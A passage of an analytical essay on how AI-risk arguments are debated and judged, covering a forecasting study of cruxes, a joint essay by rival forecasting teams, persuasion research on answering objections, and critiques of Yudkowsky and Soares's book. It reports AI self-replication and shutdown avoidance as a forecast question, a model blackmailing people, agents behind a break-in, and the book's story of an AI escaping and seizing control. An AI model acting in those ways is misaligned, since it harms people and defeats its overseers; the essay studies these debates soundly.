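| Event happens | 30% | 1% | 29 points | 30 to 1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 15.7% | 0.05% | about 15.7 points | about 300 to 1 |

If the event happens, both people become more worried and the sceptic's estimate rises tenfold, but the gap between their estimates widens by nine percentage points. Measured as a ratio, their disagreement shrinks a great deal. Anyone who reports that a debate "narrowed" or "widened" a disagreement should therefore say which measure they used.

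Each of them also expects the other's estimate to change more. On the believer's odds, the gap between their estimates will average about 19.7 points afterwards, hardly smaller than today's. On the sceptic's odds, it will average about 16.3, because the sceptic thinks the event probably won't happen and the believer will then have to lower their estimate. Nobody can expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, but they can expect this of someone they think has the odds wrong, so neither is being stubborn.

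Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures of this kind. The value of information is how much a person expects to learn about the final question from the answer to a crux, which depends on how likely the event is and how much it would matter. The value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to narrow or widen the disagreement between two people. They calculated both on a logarithmic scale because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a move from 15% to 18%.

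### The cruxes they found

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and gave four questions about an hour each. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI calculated the risk if it didn't happen from the other answers. Here are the median answers for five events, all with a 2030 deadline:

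| Event | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| People expect weapons or other technologies that could cause extinction | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
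| The government requires tests before companies deploy AI models | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate group median, so a row needn't average out as one person's answers must.

The row about testing shows how a large disagreement can be useless as a crux. The concerned group thought required testing very likely and the sceptics thought it unlikely, yet learning the answer would not change either group's median. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that an event like this can give people reasons both to lower and to raise their estimates of the risk. A new rule might make AI safer, but governments might also pass it because AI had become frightening. A writer who asks an opponent about such an event should find out whether the opponent is thinking of its effects or of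 what it would reveal about the world.

Most of the better cruxes mattered mainly to one side. News from alignment researchers would greatly affect the concerned group but would not move the typical sceptic. The useful questions for the sceptics were about lethal technology and about AI actually seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. FRI thought they would more likely take a shift among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence than simply defer to them.

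Few questions would bring the groups closer, and the one about METR would do so the most. The sceptics thought a positive finding very unlikely, but would have raised their estimates about tenfold if there were one. This suggests that they found real demonstrations more convincing than further theory. Even so, FRI calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7 to 21.5, or roughly 5% of the disagreement.

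Part of the reason is arithmetical. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The 5% is also the effect of a single answer. FRI didn't ask how people would react if several of these events happened together, so its result doesn't show that the groups will be nearly as far apart in 2030 as they were in 2023. It does mean a writer shouldn't count on one dramatic event to settle the argument.

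### Agreement over a thousand years

FRI found more support for its third hypothesis, that the groups had different expectations for the longer term. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned participants an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the groups differed sharply on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

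FRI then asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, which included extinction, misaligned AI halving the human population, and AI reducing average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen, and the sceptics 30%. Because FRI changed both the period and the list of outcomes, we can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributed to the convergence. One sceptic said that for the group "a 1% risk is a high risk".

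A writer who treated these sceptics as people who think AI is harmless would misrepresent them. To persuade them, the writer mostly needs an argument about timing. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, thought the result suggested taking many of the same precautions whichever group is right. That's plausible for cheap measures such as safety research. But someone who expects to have four centuries to deal with the danger could still reasonably object to halting AI development now, because later generations will understand the danger better.

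In December 2025, the journal Risk Analysis published a paper by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues that reports on two studies. Its abstract appears on the Wharton School page of Philip Eyrikson Tetlock, a co-author known for his research on forecasting. The main findings are the same. Neither experts nor forecasters changed their long-term estimates, and the two groups differed less as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond, where both put the risk of extremely bad outcomes at 30 to 40%. Because the pattern appeared in two studies, it is less likely to be a quirk of 22 people. According to the abstract, participants also registered their cruxes in advance, so in 2030 other people can check whether they change their minds as they said they would. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues don't claim that the result holds for other experts or for topics other than AI.

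### Why so few people moved

Motivated reasoning is an obvious possible explanation for the tournament's result. Karger and colleagues find the result puzzling if participants weighed evidence impartially, but less puzzling if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues note that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

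This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. Someone who sincerely expects AI to be manageable until it becomes much more capable will also make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. Anyone who mostly talks to worried people, as McCluskey did, will probably overestimate how worried others are. The superforecasters didn't change their minds either, so a full explanation has to cover them too. One commenter on FRI's summary argued that the two groups' motives are unequal, because people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster has little to lose by going from 0.1% to 2%. That may be true, but a superforecaster's reputation depends partly on not being swayed by dramatic stories.

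The fourth hypothesis was that the groups had different worldviews that went beyond AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, when a more intelligent one arrived. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future.

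It isn't clear that this last difference is a general one. Another commenter noted that the study doesn't show whether concerned participants trust long arguments on every subject or only on this one, where it might be special pleading. A third suggested that they may have no choice but to rely on such arguments, because nobody has ever built a superhuman AI or a technology that kills everyone. Sceptics can appeal to that historical record, while anyone who expects a break with it has to supply a theory. I expect both explanations are partly true, but only a study of the same people on other topics could separate them.

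Another commenter was harsher, writing that if an argument fails to move smart people with a good forecasting record to anything like its author's view, that is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. Such a failure is some evidence against the argument, but probably not that strong. The superforecasters earned their record on questions that stayed open for an average of 214 days, and FRI says nobody knows how much accuracy declines over many decades. The sceptics' arguments also failed to bring AI safety researchers anywhere near 0.1%.

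*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. It traces the dispute over existential risk to causal premises more than to values. This fits the FRI study, where both groups thought extinction would be terrible but disagreed about what leads to it. However, podcast guests are a small and unusual sample, and people can also arrive at causal premises through motivated reasoning.

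Another, simpler possibility is that both groups had already taken the main arguments into account, so hearing them again gave them little reason to change their minds. The sceptics had spent months on these questions in the tournament, and the concerned participants worked on AI for a living.

### Writing one text together

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint essay that followed an exchange of separate replies between the two teams. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July, where members of both teams looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, couldn't find any. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, then wrote a draft based on conversations with the others, and they rewrote it until everyone was satisfied that it represented their views.

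The essay lists 11 points of agreement, the first two of which concern "strong AGI". The teams define this as AI systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal at all if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade.

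They also agree on several forecasts. AI systems may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but may still fail at simple errands such as booking a flight in 2029. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. AI will matter at least as much as the internet. Both teams consider alignment unsolved and expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests don't detect. They would keep AI from controlling critical systems autonomously, require companies to be open about safety, protect whistleblowers and build up technical expertise in government. They also agree that improving AI rapidly in secret would be dangerous.

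Some of this agreement has little substance. The claim that strong AGI would transform the world is nearly true by definition. People can call something "possible" by 2028 without committing to a probability, and the *AI 2027* team accepts the point about 2029 "only barely". Its members' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

The two teams still disagree mainly about whether anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade. They also disagree about what would keep strong AGI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely largely on controls other than alignment. The *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail as systems become more superhuman, unless someone has solved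 alignment.

The joint essay did several things that the separate replies had not. Previously, the *AI 2027* team had to guess how long Narayanan and Kapoor thought normal technology would last. In the joint essay, the two men give a rough figure. It also specifies that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". The *AI 2027* authors say plainly, in a text their critics signed, that the scenario in their title is faster than they expect. A policy writer can now recommend whistleblower protection or outside audits without first settling which team is right.

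Asterisk's essay also helps readers avoid citing evidence that can't decide the dispute. For example, an AI system outscoring the best humans on ARC-AGI-3, one of the benchmarks it names, wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. They agreed with the other team that this could happen by 2027 or 2028, but doubted that high scores would mean AI could do people's jobs. A better test would be whether AI replaces workers in occupations where it already does well on benchmarks. The teams said they were working on measures to tell their two futures apart. One reader asked in the comments what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view, and the essay doesn't answer that.

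### Judging engagement without agreement

The participants in FRI's study did nearly everything that critics of risk arguments ask for. They read the other side's case, discussed it for dozens of hours, restated it fairly well and said what would change their minds. Afterward, one group's median risk estimate was still more than 160 times the other's. If adequate engagement required agreement, hardly anyone could achieve it, and writers would have a reason to choose opponents who are easy to persuade. Agreement can also come from vague wording or from outside events such as the release of GPT-4.

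Experience in other fields has been similar. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Clark and Tetlock surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. The survey covered only people who finished their projects, so it probably overstates how well the method works.

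A more reasonable test is whether the exchange improved the argument. The writer may have corrected a misreading, dropped a premise, narrowed the conclusion or discovered that the real dispute is about timing. An exchange can do any of this without changing the opponent's mind. If months of discussion change nothing in a draft, readers may fairly wonder whether the writer was listening, although a very good draft could need no changes.

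Writers can try this without a research institute by asking one informed opponent to suggest events that might happen in the next few years and adding some of their own. For each event, both people write down its probability, the risk if it happens, and the risk if it doesn't. After checking that the two risks, weighted by the event's probability, average to each person's overall estimate, they can discard events that would change neither estimate and agree on who will judge whether the others have happened. The published argument can then report both people's numbers. It should include any events that would lower the writer's estimate, since a committed writer is most likely to forget those by 2030.

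## How leaving out rival views affects credibility and persuasion

Publishing an opponent's numbers next to one's own makes an argument easier to check but may not make it more convincing. The credibility an argument deserves depends on how well its reasons support its conclusion, given the objections people have raised. Researchers measure the credibility an audience actually gives it by asking people how trustworthy the author seems or how far they agree.

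Leaving out a rival view can make a text less credible but more persuasive to some readers, as the invented triage of objections shows. If its author omits the objection about alignment training and puts the chance that all three premises are true at 0.28 instead of 0.18, the text overstates the author's confidence and deserves less trust. Readers who don't know the objection can't tell, and may find the higher figure more persuasive. Readers who know it may decide that the author is ignorant or evasive, and then distrust even the sound parts.

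Audiences also give credibility to arguments that deserve none. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a 2024 AI Impacts survey by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, showed each respondent one of eleven arguments that advanced AI might threaten humanity. One was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, and respondents rated it third most compelling.

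### Mentioning an objection and answering it

Researchers who study persuasion distinguish three kinds of message. A one-sided message doesn't mention opposing arguments. A refutational two-sided message states them and tries to refute them, and a non-refutational one mentions them without answering them. For example, a writer might mention that some biologists think controls on laboratory supplies would stop an AI from making a virus. The message is refutational if the writer then explains why the controls would fail, and non-refutational if the writer doesn't respond to the claim.

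In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) comparing one-sided messages with messages that mention opposing arguments. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe 2002) gives the main results. Messages that raised and refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of .08 across 42 studies. Messages that raised opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of −.05 across 65 studies. O'Keefe explains the second result by arguing that an advocate who raises an objection and leaves it unanswered gives the audience a reason to disagree.

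Mike Allen had found the same order eight years earlier in *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* (1991). He tested two predictions. The first was that whether a one-sided or two-sided message persuades more would depend on whether the audience already favoured the conclusion. His results did not fit this, so they give little support to the common advice to leave out objections when speaking to people who already agree. The second was that two-sided messages would do better because people discount a message that seems biased. Allen thought his results fitted this prediction, but discounting can't be the whole explanation, because then mentioning an objection would help even without a reply.

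O'Keefe's 1999 review also found that when advertisements mentioned a drawback without answering it, the source seemed more credible and persuasion did not reliably fall. Persuasion did fall when messages on other subjects did the same. A likely reason for the difference is that people expect advertisers to hide defects, so an admission surprises them. Arguments about AI risk are usually more like political messages than advertisements. But people who share Gebru's suspicion that AI companies profit from talk of extinction may read a company's warning much as they read an advertisement, and they might respond well if the company admits some weaknesses in its argument.

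Other good practices besides answering objections also seem to help. O'Keefe's other reviews found average correlations of .10 for stating the conclusion explicitly, .07 for naming sources and .14 for stating the supporting argument more fully. Marcus's main complaint was that nobody had explained how superintelligence leads to everyone's death. A writer with room for one more paragraph might therefore persuade more people by explaining that step than by answering another critic, and the explanation would also address Marcus's objection.

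### How big .08 is

A standard conversion, the binomial effect size display, turns a correlation into two percentages by adding half of it to 50% and subtracting half from 50%:

50% ± (0.08 ÷ 2) = 54% and 46%

If half of all readers end up agreeing, a correlation of 0.08 means that 54 in 100 readers of the refutational message agree, compared with 46 in 100 readers of the one-sided message. Squaring the correlation gives 0.0064, so the choice of message accounts for about 0.6% of the variance in how persuaded people are. The rest comes from other factors, such as what they believed beforehand.

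The conversion has some limits. It assumes groups of equal size and an overall agreement rate of 50%, which is unlikely for a claim such as "AI will probably kill everyone". If a share *p* of all readers ends up agreeing, the difference between the groups is 2 × r × √(p(1 − p)), where r is the correlation. It shrinks as agreement becomes very rare or very common:

| Share of all readers who agree | Refutational / one-sided, per 100 | Non-refutational / one-sided, per 100 |
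|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 / 46 | 47.5 / 52.5 |
| 10% | 12.4 / 7.6 | 8.5 / 11.5 |

Also, most people in such experiments mark a point on a scale rather than simply agreeing or disagreeing, and the conversion treats everyone above the middle as if they had been persuaded. A correlation of .08 could come from a few people changing their minds completely or from many shifting very slightly, so it doesn't mean that 8% of readers changed their minds.

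### What an average can't promise

In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in writing persuasive messages, such as whether to tell a story, use humour or mention the other side. The average effect of a choice was typically a correlation of about .10. They compare this to a difference of 3 points on a scale like IQ, where a correlation of .08 would be about 2.4 points.

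The average for two-sided against one-sided messages, over 107 studies, was −.002, the closest to zero of all 30. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the figure combines messages that answer objections with messages that only mention them, and the two effects cancel out:

(42 × 0.08 − 65 × 0.05) ÷ 107 ≈ 0.001

A writer who hears that "sidedness makes no difference" should therefore ask which kind of two-sided message the speaker means.

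The more important finding is that the results vary widely. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 95% prediction intervals, which show where the result of one new study will probably fall. (A confidence interval shows only where the average probably is.) The prediction interval for sidedness ran from −.277 to .273. By the same conversion as before, this means that in the next experiment 64 in 100 people could plausibly agree with the one-sided message and 36 in 100 with the two-sided one, or the reverse.

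Some of that spread must come from combining the two kinds of message. But separating studies by conditions such as the type of message or audience rarely made results dependable. Of 93 intervals that accounted for one such condition, 90 still included both positive and negative values. O'Keefe and Hoeken conclude that advisers should recommend the option that does better on average, but warn that it will sometimes do worse and that the choice probably won't matter much.

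They caution that even these small averages are too high if journals published mainly the studies with larger effects. They also caution that the figures compare messages with each other and don't measure how persuasive each one is on its own, so two excellent arguments for AI risk could both change many minds and still differ very little in their effect. A small difference can also matter in a close election, or when a message reaches as many people as Coxon's posts did.

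### Experiments with AI risk messages

The survey with the dummy argument also came close to testing how rival views affect an AI risk message. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* summarizes each of the ten real arguments and lists selected counterarguments. Respondents estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated again.

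At first, Grace and Young showed people the counterarguments too, without replies. Of the 40 people in these results, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same, though many said they found the argument fairly compelling. If each person who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split this uneven would happen about once in 80 times. Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it.

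This agrees with O'Keefe's result for non-refutational messages, but the difference is far larger than a correlation of −.05 would suggest. I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the difference, because AI Impacts compared people in different rounds instead of assigning them at random. It also describes the poll as small and "scrappy". People's answers depended heavily on whether they used a text box, a slider or buttons, and one respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. When a short summary comes with a list of objections, some people may also judge the argument mainly by the length of the list.

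A reader suggested following each counterargument with a response, which would have made the materials a refutational message. The poll didn't include this version, though its results would have been the most useful to writers.

The argument from expert opinion, which many advocates use and which is close to what readers took from Coxon's posts, did worst in the poll at raising estimates of extinction risk. It mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, while the median respondent had started at 11%. The same reader suspected that people moved towards the experts' number. If so, citing experts can reduce concern among people who were already more worried than those experts.

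Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied something closer to a refutational message. Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes in March 2026, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. For instance, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data.

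Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after, the average estimate of existential risk, assuming AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it. People who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, by an average of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

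The event shows that an audience can hear objections and still become more worried, at least when the speaker has a chance to reply. It can't show whether the objections helped, because nobody heard the talk without them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and was already very worried. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have been unimpressed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. They suggest experts were better able to engage with Kestin's questions, which is plausible, but two people are far too few to show it.

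In the Munk Debate of June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records that the sceptics won by a three-point swing. Audience support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, according to a comment on Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

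Voting in the hall broke down, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email, and the first figure to circulate was 61%. Nobody seems to know how many people replied. Even with 500 replies, chance could move the result by about four points either way, so the vote is hardly evidence that anyone changed their mind, though 92% had said beforehand that they might.

Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, thought they had not answered the other side's familiar appeals, such as the point that people have always feared new technology. As another example, one commenter said that when Mitchell claimed a superintelligent AI would not misinterpret our goals, Bengio and Tegmark could have replied that it might understand them perfectly and not care. Such a reply might have helped, but a single debate isn't enough evidence to tell. Two people who watched it disagreed about whether Mitchell's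 dismissive manner had hurt her reputation or made her look confident.

Other tests of AI risk messages either varied the topic or varied nothing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested different themes on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August. The consultancy recommends starting with current problems such as lost jobs, then discussing the break-in at Hugging Face, and ending with future catastrophes. In the pilot study for *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, but people who have just read a warning may say this out of politeness.

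These results may help a campaigner choose a topic, but they don't show whether to mention Narayanan and Kapoor. None of the tests randomly assigned people to read the same AI risk message with or without rival views, and none compared leaving an objection unanswered with answering it.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to read one of five versions of an argument. The first would leave out an objection and the second would only mention it. The others would add a weak reply, a strong reply, or an admission that the author has no answer yet. Researchers would measure agreement and trust in the author, then measure them again after people had read a critic. According to O'Keefe and Hoeken, a study needs 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .10, but the median study they reviewed had 161. Detecting a correlation of .08 would take about 1,200 people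 to compare two versions, so all five would need about 3,000.

### When honesty and persuasion conflict

Honesty and persuasion usually don't conflict when a writer has a good answer to an objection, since giving the answer is fair to the critic and tends to convince slightly more people. The conflict arises mainly when the writer can't answer the objection.

Suppose a writer has no good reply to Xing's point that controls on laboratory supplies would hinder an AI trying to make a virus. The writer can leave the point out, reply that a superintelligence would find a way round any controls, or admit to having no good answer yet. The reply about superintelligence is weak because it asserts what Xing doubts, but it still counts as refutational, since O'Keefe's category requires only an attempt at refutation. Admitting to having no good answer is non-refutational.

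If the averages applied here, and half of readers agreed overall, the weak rebuttal would win about 8 more readers in 100 than silence would, and the honest admission would win about 5 fewer than silence. That puts the weak rebuttal ahead of the admission by about 13 readers in 100. This estimate is crude because it subtracts averages from different sets of experiments, which may well have used better refutations than this one. The real gap could be much smaller, or could favor the admission. But the estimate is large enough to show why a campaigner might be tempted to use the weak rebuttal.

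The gain probably also depends on who is reading. O'Keefe reports that strong arguments have a bigger advantage over weak ones when people examine a message closely, which he points out gives someone with poor arguments a reason to discourage scrutiny. A weak reply is more likely to work on people scrolling through a thread than on officials drafting a law or book reviewers who know the literature. Those officials and reviewers are often the readers whose agreement matters most for policy.

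Admitting a problem may also affect trust and persuasion differently, as it did in the advertisements O'Keefe reviewed. Neither AI Impacts nor Kestin and Soares asked people how much they trusted the person making the argument, so their results can't show whether an admission that somewhat reduces agreement also increases trust. This is worth studying because people who warn about AI will need the public to believe their later warnings too.

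Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might argue that the stakes are too high to lose supporters by being candid, but misleading people to save lives makes sense only if the danger is real, and an unanswered objection is a reason to doubt that it is. People who believe that alarm about AI will delay medical cures could use the same reasoning to justify bad arguments. Readers who knew that both sides reasoned this way would have little reason to trust either.

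Candour can mislead people too. An author can gain a reputation for honesty by admitting a trivial flaw, such as an out-of-date chart, while saying nothing about an objection that would sink the argument. The audience would then trust the argument more without good reason. A reader can judge an admission by asking how much the conclusion would change if the admitted objection were right.

A writer can state how much an unanswered objection would change the estimate. In the triage example, the text could say of the supply objection, "We have no good answer to this yet. If the critics are right, our estimate falls from 28% to about 25%." A bare mention leaves readers to guess how much the objection weakens the case, and many will guess too high. With the number, they get an accurate idea of the effect, which they don't get from silence or a weak rebuttal. Nobody seems to have tested whether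 adding the number also wins back readers that the admission would otherwise lose.

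## Judging a published risk argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think it comes closer than any other text to a standard case for AI doom, and people probably accuse it of ignoring critics more often than any other risk argument. Both sides have interests in this dispute. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Barnett and his co-authors founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin their paper by noting that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

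### The argument

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the thesis in full. If anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", and with roughly today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. In paraphrase, the reasons are:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence eventually if nobody stops them. Companies are trying to, nothing in physics forbids it, and AI systems may speed up the work.
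2. Engineers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will do.
3. Training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense in which a chess program wants to win.
4. It won't want what its makers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and those people turned out to crave ice cream.
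5. Keeping humans alive is not the most efficient way to satisfy alien wants. In a conflict, a superintelligence would beat us as easily as a modern army would beat cavalry from 1825.
6. Engineers have to solve all this before the system is able to kill everyone, because afterwards nobody will be left to learn from a failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should sign a treaty to stop any research that could lead to superintelligence. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

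This argument can be stated in a way its supporters accept. Peter Wildeford, a reviewer who is much less pessimistic than the authors, drew up a similar list. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a defence of the book, MIRI researcher Max Harms reproduces Wildeford's list as a good account of the book's central points.

The title is stronger than the thesis because it leaves out the condition about current techniques and present understanding. To get from the thesis to the title, Yudkowsky and Soares need to add that either people will build superintelligence before their understanding improves much, or the improvement won't be enough. They don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, so they have to argue for the second possibility. Most of the serious complaints about the book are that they don't make this argument.

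### Four kinds of complaint

Collier worries about superintelligence herself, but in *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk, she complains that the argument is missing premises. Her main example is fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump rapidly from below human level to far above it. By her count, it gets two sentences in the introduction and no defence. Yet she thinks the authors need it to show that humanity gets only one chance and that methods that work on today's systems will fail.

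She also thinks they use evidence selectively. In chapter two, they argue that AI systems will have alien values because engineers grow AI, but Yudkowsky predicted alien values in 2006, when he assumed engineers would write AI by hand. Harms remembers the older argument differently, as the claim that nobody knew how to write the right values by hand or how to design a process that would arrive at them. If that's right, the conclusion may hold for both kinds of AI. But authors who reach the same conclusion from opposite starting points should say what kind of AI would have led them to a different conclusion.

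Buck Shlegeris, who works on reducing the risk of AI takeover, complains that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves counterarguments unanswered. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Shlegeris considers the book's first two parts the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but would tell people to skip the third. Shlegeris objects that the world may change a great deal before anyone builds superintelligence, in ways that affect whether everyone dies. The book needs a premise ruling this out to get from its thesis to its title. He can consistently recommend the book despite this gap, since the best available introduction to a problem may still fail to prove its conclusion.

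Barnett and colleagues object that no evidence could refute the theory. In the book's main chapter on misalignment, they found about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and effectively no empirical research. The book's online supplement does offer six lines of evidence for "alien drives", including a model that blackmailed people, one that called itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that led users into delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human. They add that if friendly behaviour doesn't count against the theory, because an AI might be friendly for many reasons, then no behaviour could.

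These two criticisms don't fit together well, because if human-like misbehaviour is evidence against alien drives, then evidence can count against the theory. The charge that nothing could count against it works better as a criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares argue. Barnett and colleagues say that the two foresaw neither today's language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had always allowed for both. Yudkowsky and Soares could best answer this charge by publishing a crux.

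Whether an AI's drives are human or alien also matters less than Barnett and colleagues suggest. One reader of their essay objected that a human who became superintelligent could be a disaster too, just because that person's preferences would differ from everybody else's. The essay also compares AI to a coworker who brings cookies to the office and whom nobody suspects of poisoning them. This comparison assumes too much, because we have long experience of coworkers, and nobody trained them by correcting them repeatedly until they offered cookies.

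Their best argument is against the ice cream example, which compares AI training to evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the method that trains AI systems, adjusts every number in the network directly, so it is more like the way a human brain learns than like evolution. A brain can learn values very predictably, as when a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest comes to condemn it too. This weakens the analogy with evolution a good deal. But many different goals could lead to the same behaviour during training, and the argument doesn't show that training will produce the intended one.

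Kraus, writing in Lawfare, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares treat three open questions as settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. For example, they argue that alignment is hard by comparing it to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where mistakes are difficult to correct. Their supplement adds ways superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons. Kraus points out that this is just another analogy, and that one could reply that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants.

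Kraus uses the book's own story to challenge its view of who would win. Three chapters describe how an AI called Sable escapes from its makers, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. People could strengthen each obstacle it gets past. Companies could guard their models better, biology labs could tighten their security, and cheap AI systems could read everything a more powerful one writes.

Kraus also finds it implausible that Sable's makers do no real safety testing, that intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and that nobody suspects AI of causing the plague. Events in 2026 partly support Kraus's doubts. People traced the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents, and Senator Sanders promised a bill soon after Coxon resigned. But those agents were far less capable than Sable, which might hide its role better, and a promised bill is still far from becoming law.

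### What a short book owes its readers

Yudkowsky and Soares answer some objections in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Collier lists five from chapter five alone, including that people might be useful to an AI, trade with it or make good pets. Kraus says they spend many paragraphs on whether AI could do the alignment research for us. Each chapter also ends with a QR code that links to the supplement, where they answer many more objections.

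A book for the public can leave a lot to a website, because few of its readers need a history of neural networks or a reply to every academic. Mowshowitz reasonably defends the book as non-technical and limited in length. If we are judging whether the authors have an answer, an online reply counts in full, so Barnett and colleagues and Kraus were right to look online before criticising them. But it counts for much less in judging whether the book gives its readers good grounds for its conclusion, because many of them will never go online to read it.

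Yudkowsky and Soares set a fairly high standard for their book when they say, in *Resources for Introduction*, that they wrote it "to stand on its own and to cover the entire core argument". An objection that would defeat the core argument therefore belongs in the book, even if it gets only a short paragraph and a pointer to the full reply. The book has three chapters about Sable, so it had room for such a paragraph.

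Lack of space may not have been the main reason for omitting objections. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* reports that MIRI believes the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped messages and might respond to a clear and unambivalent one. That is a reason to state the thesis boldly, but little reason to leave out an objection one can answer, since answering objections tends to persuade slightly better than omitting them.

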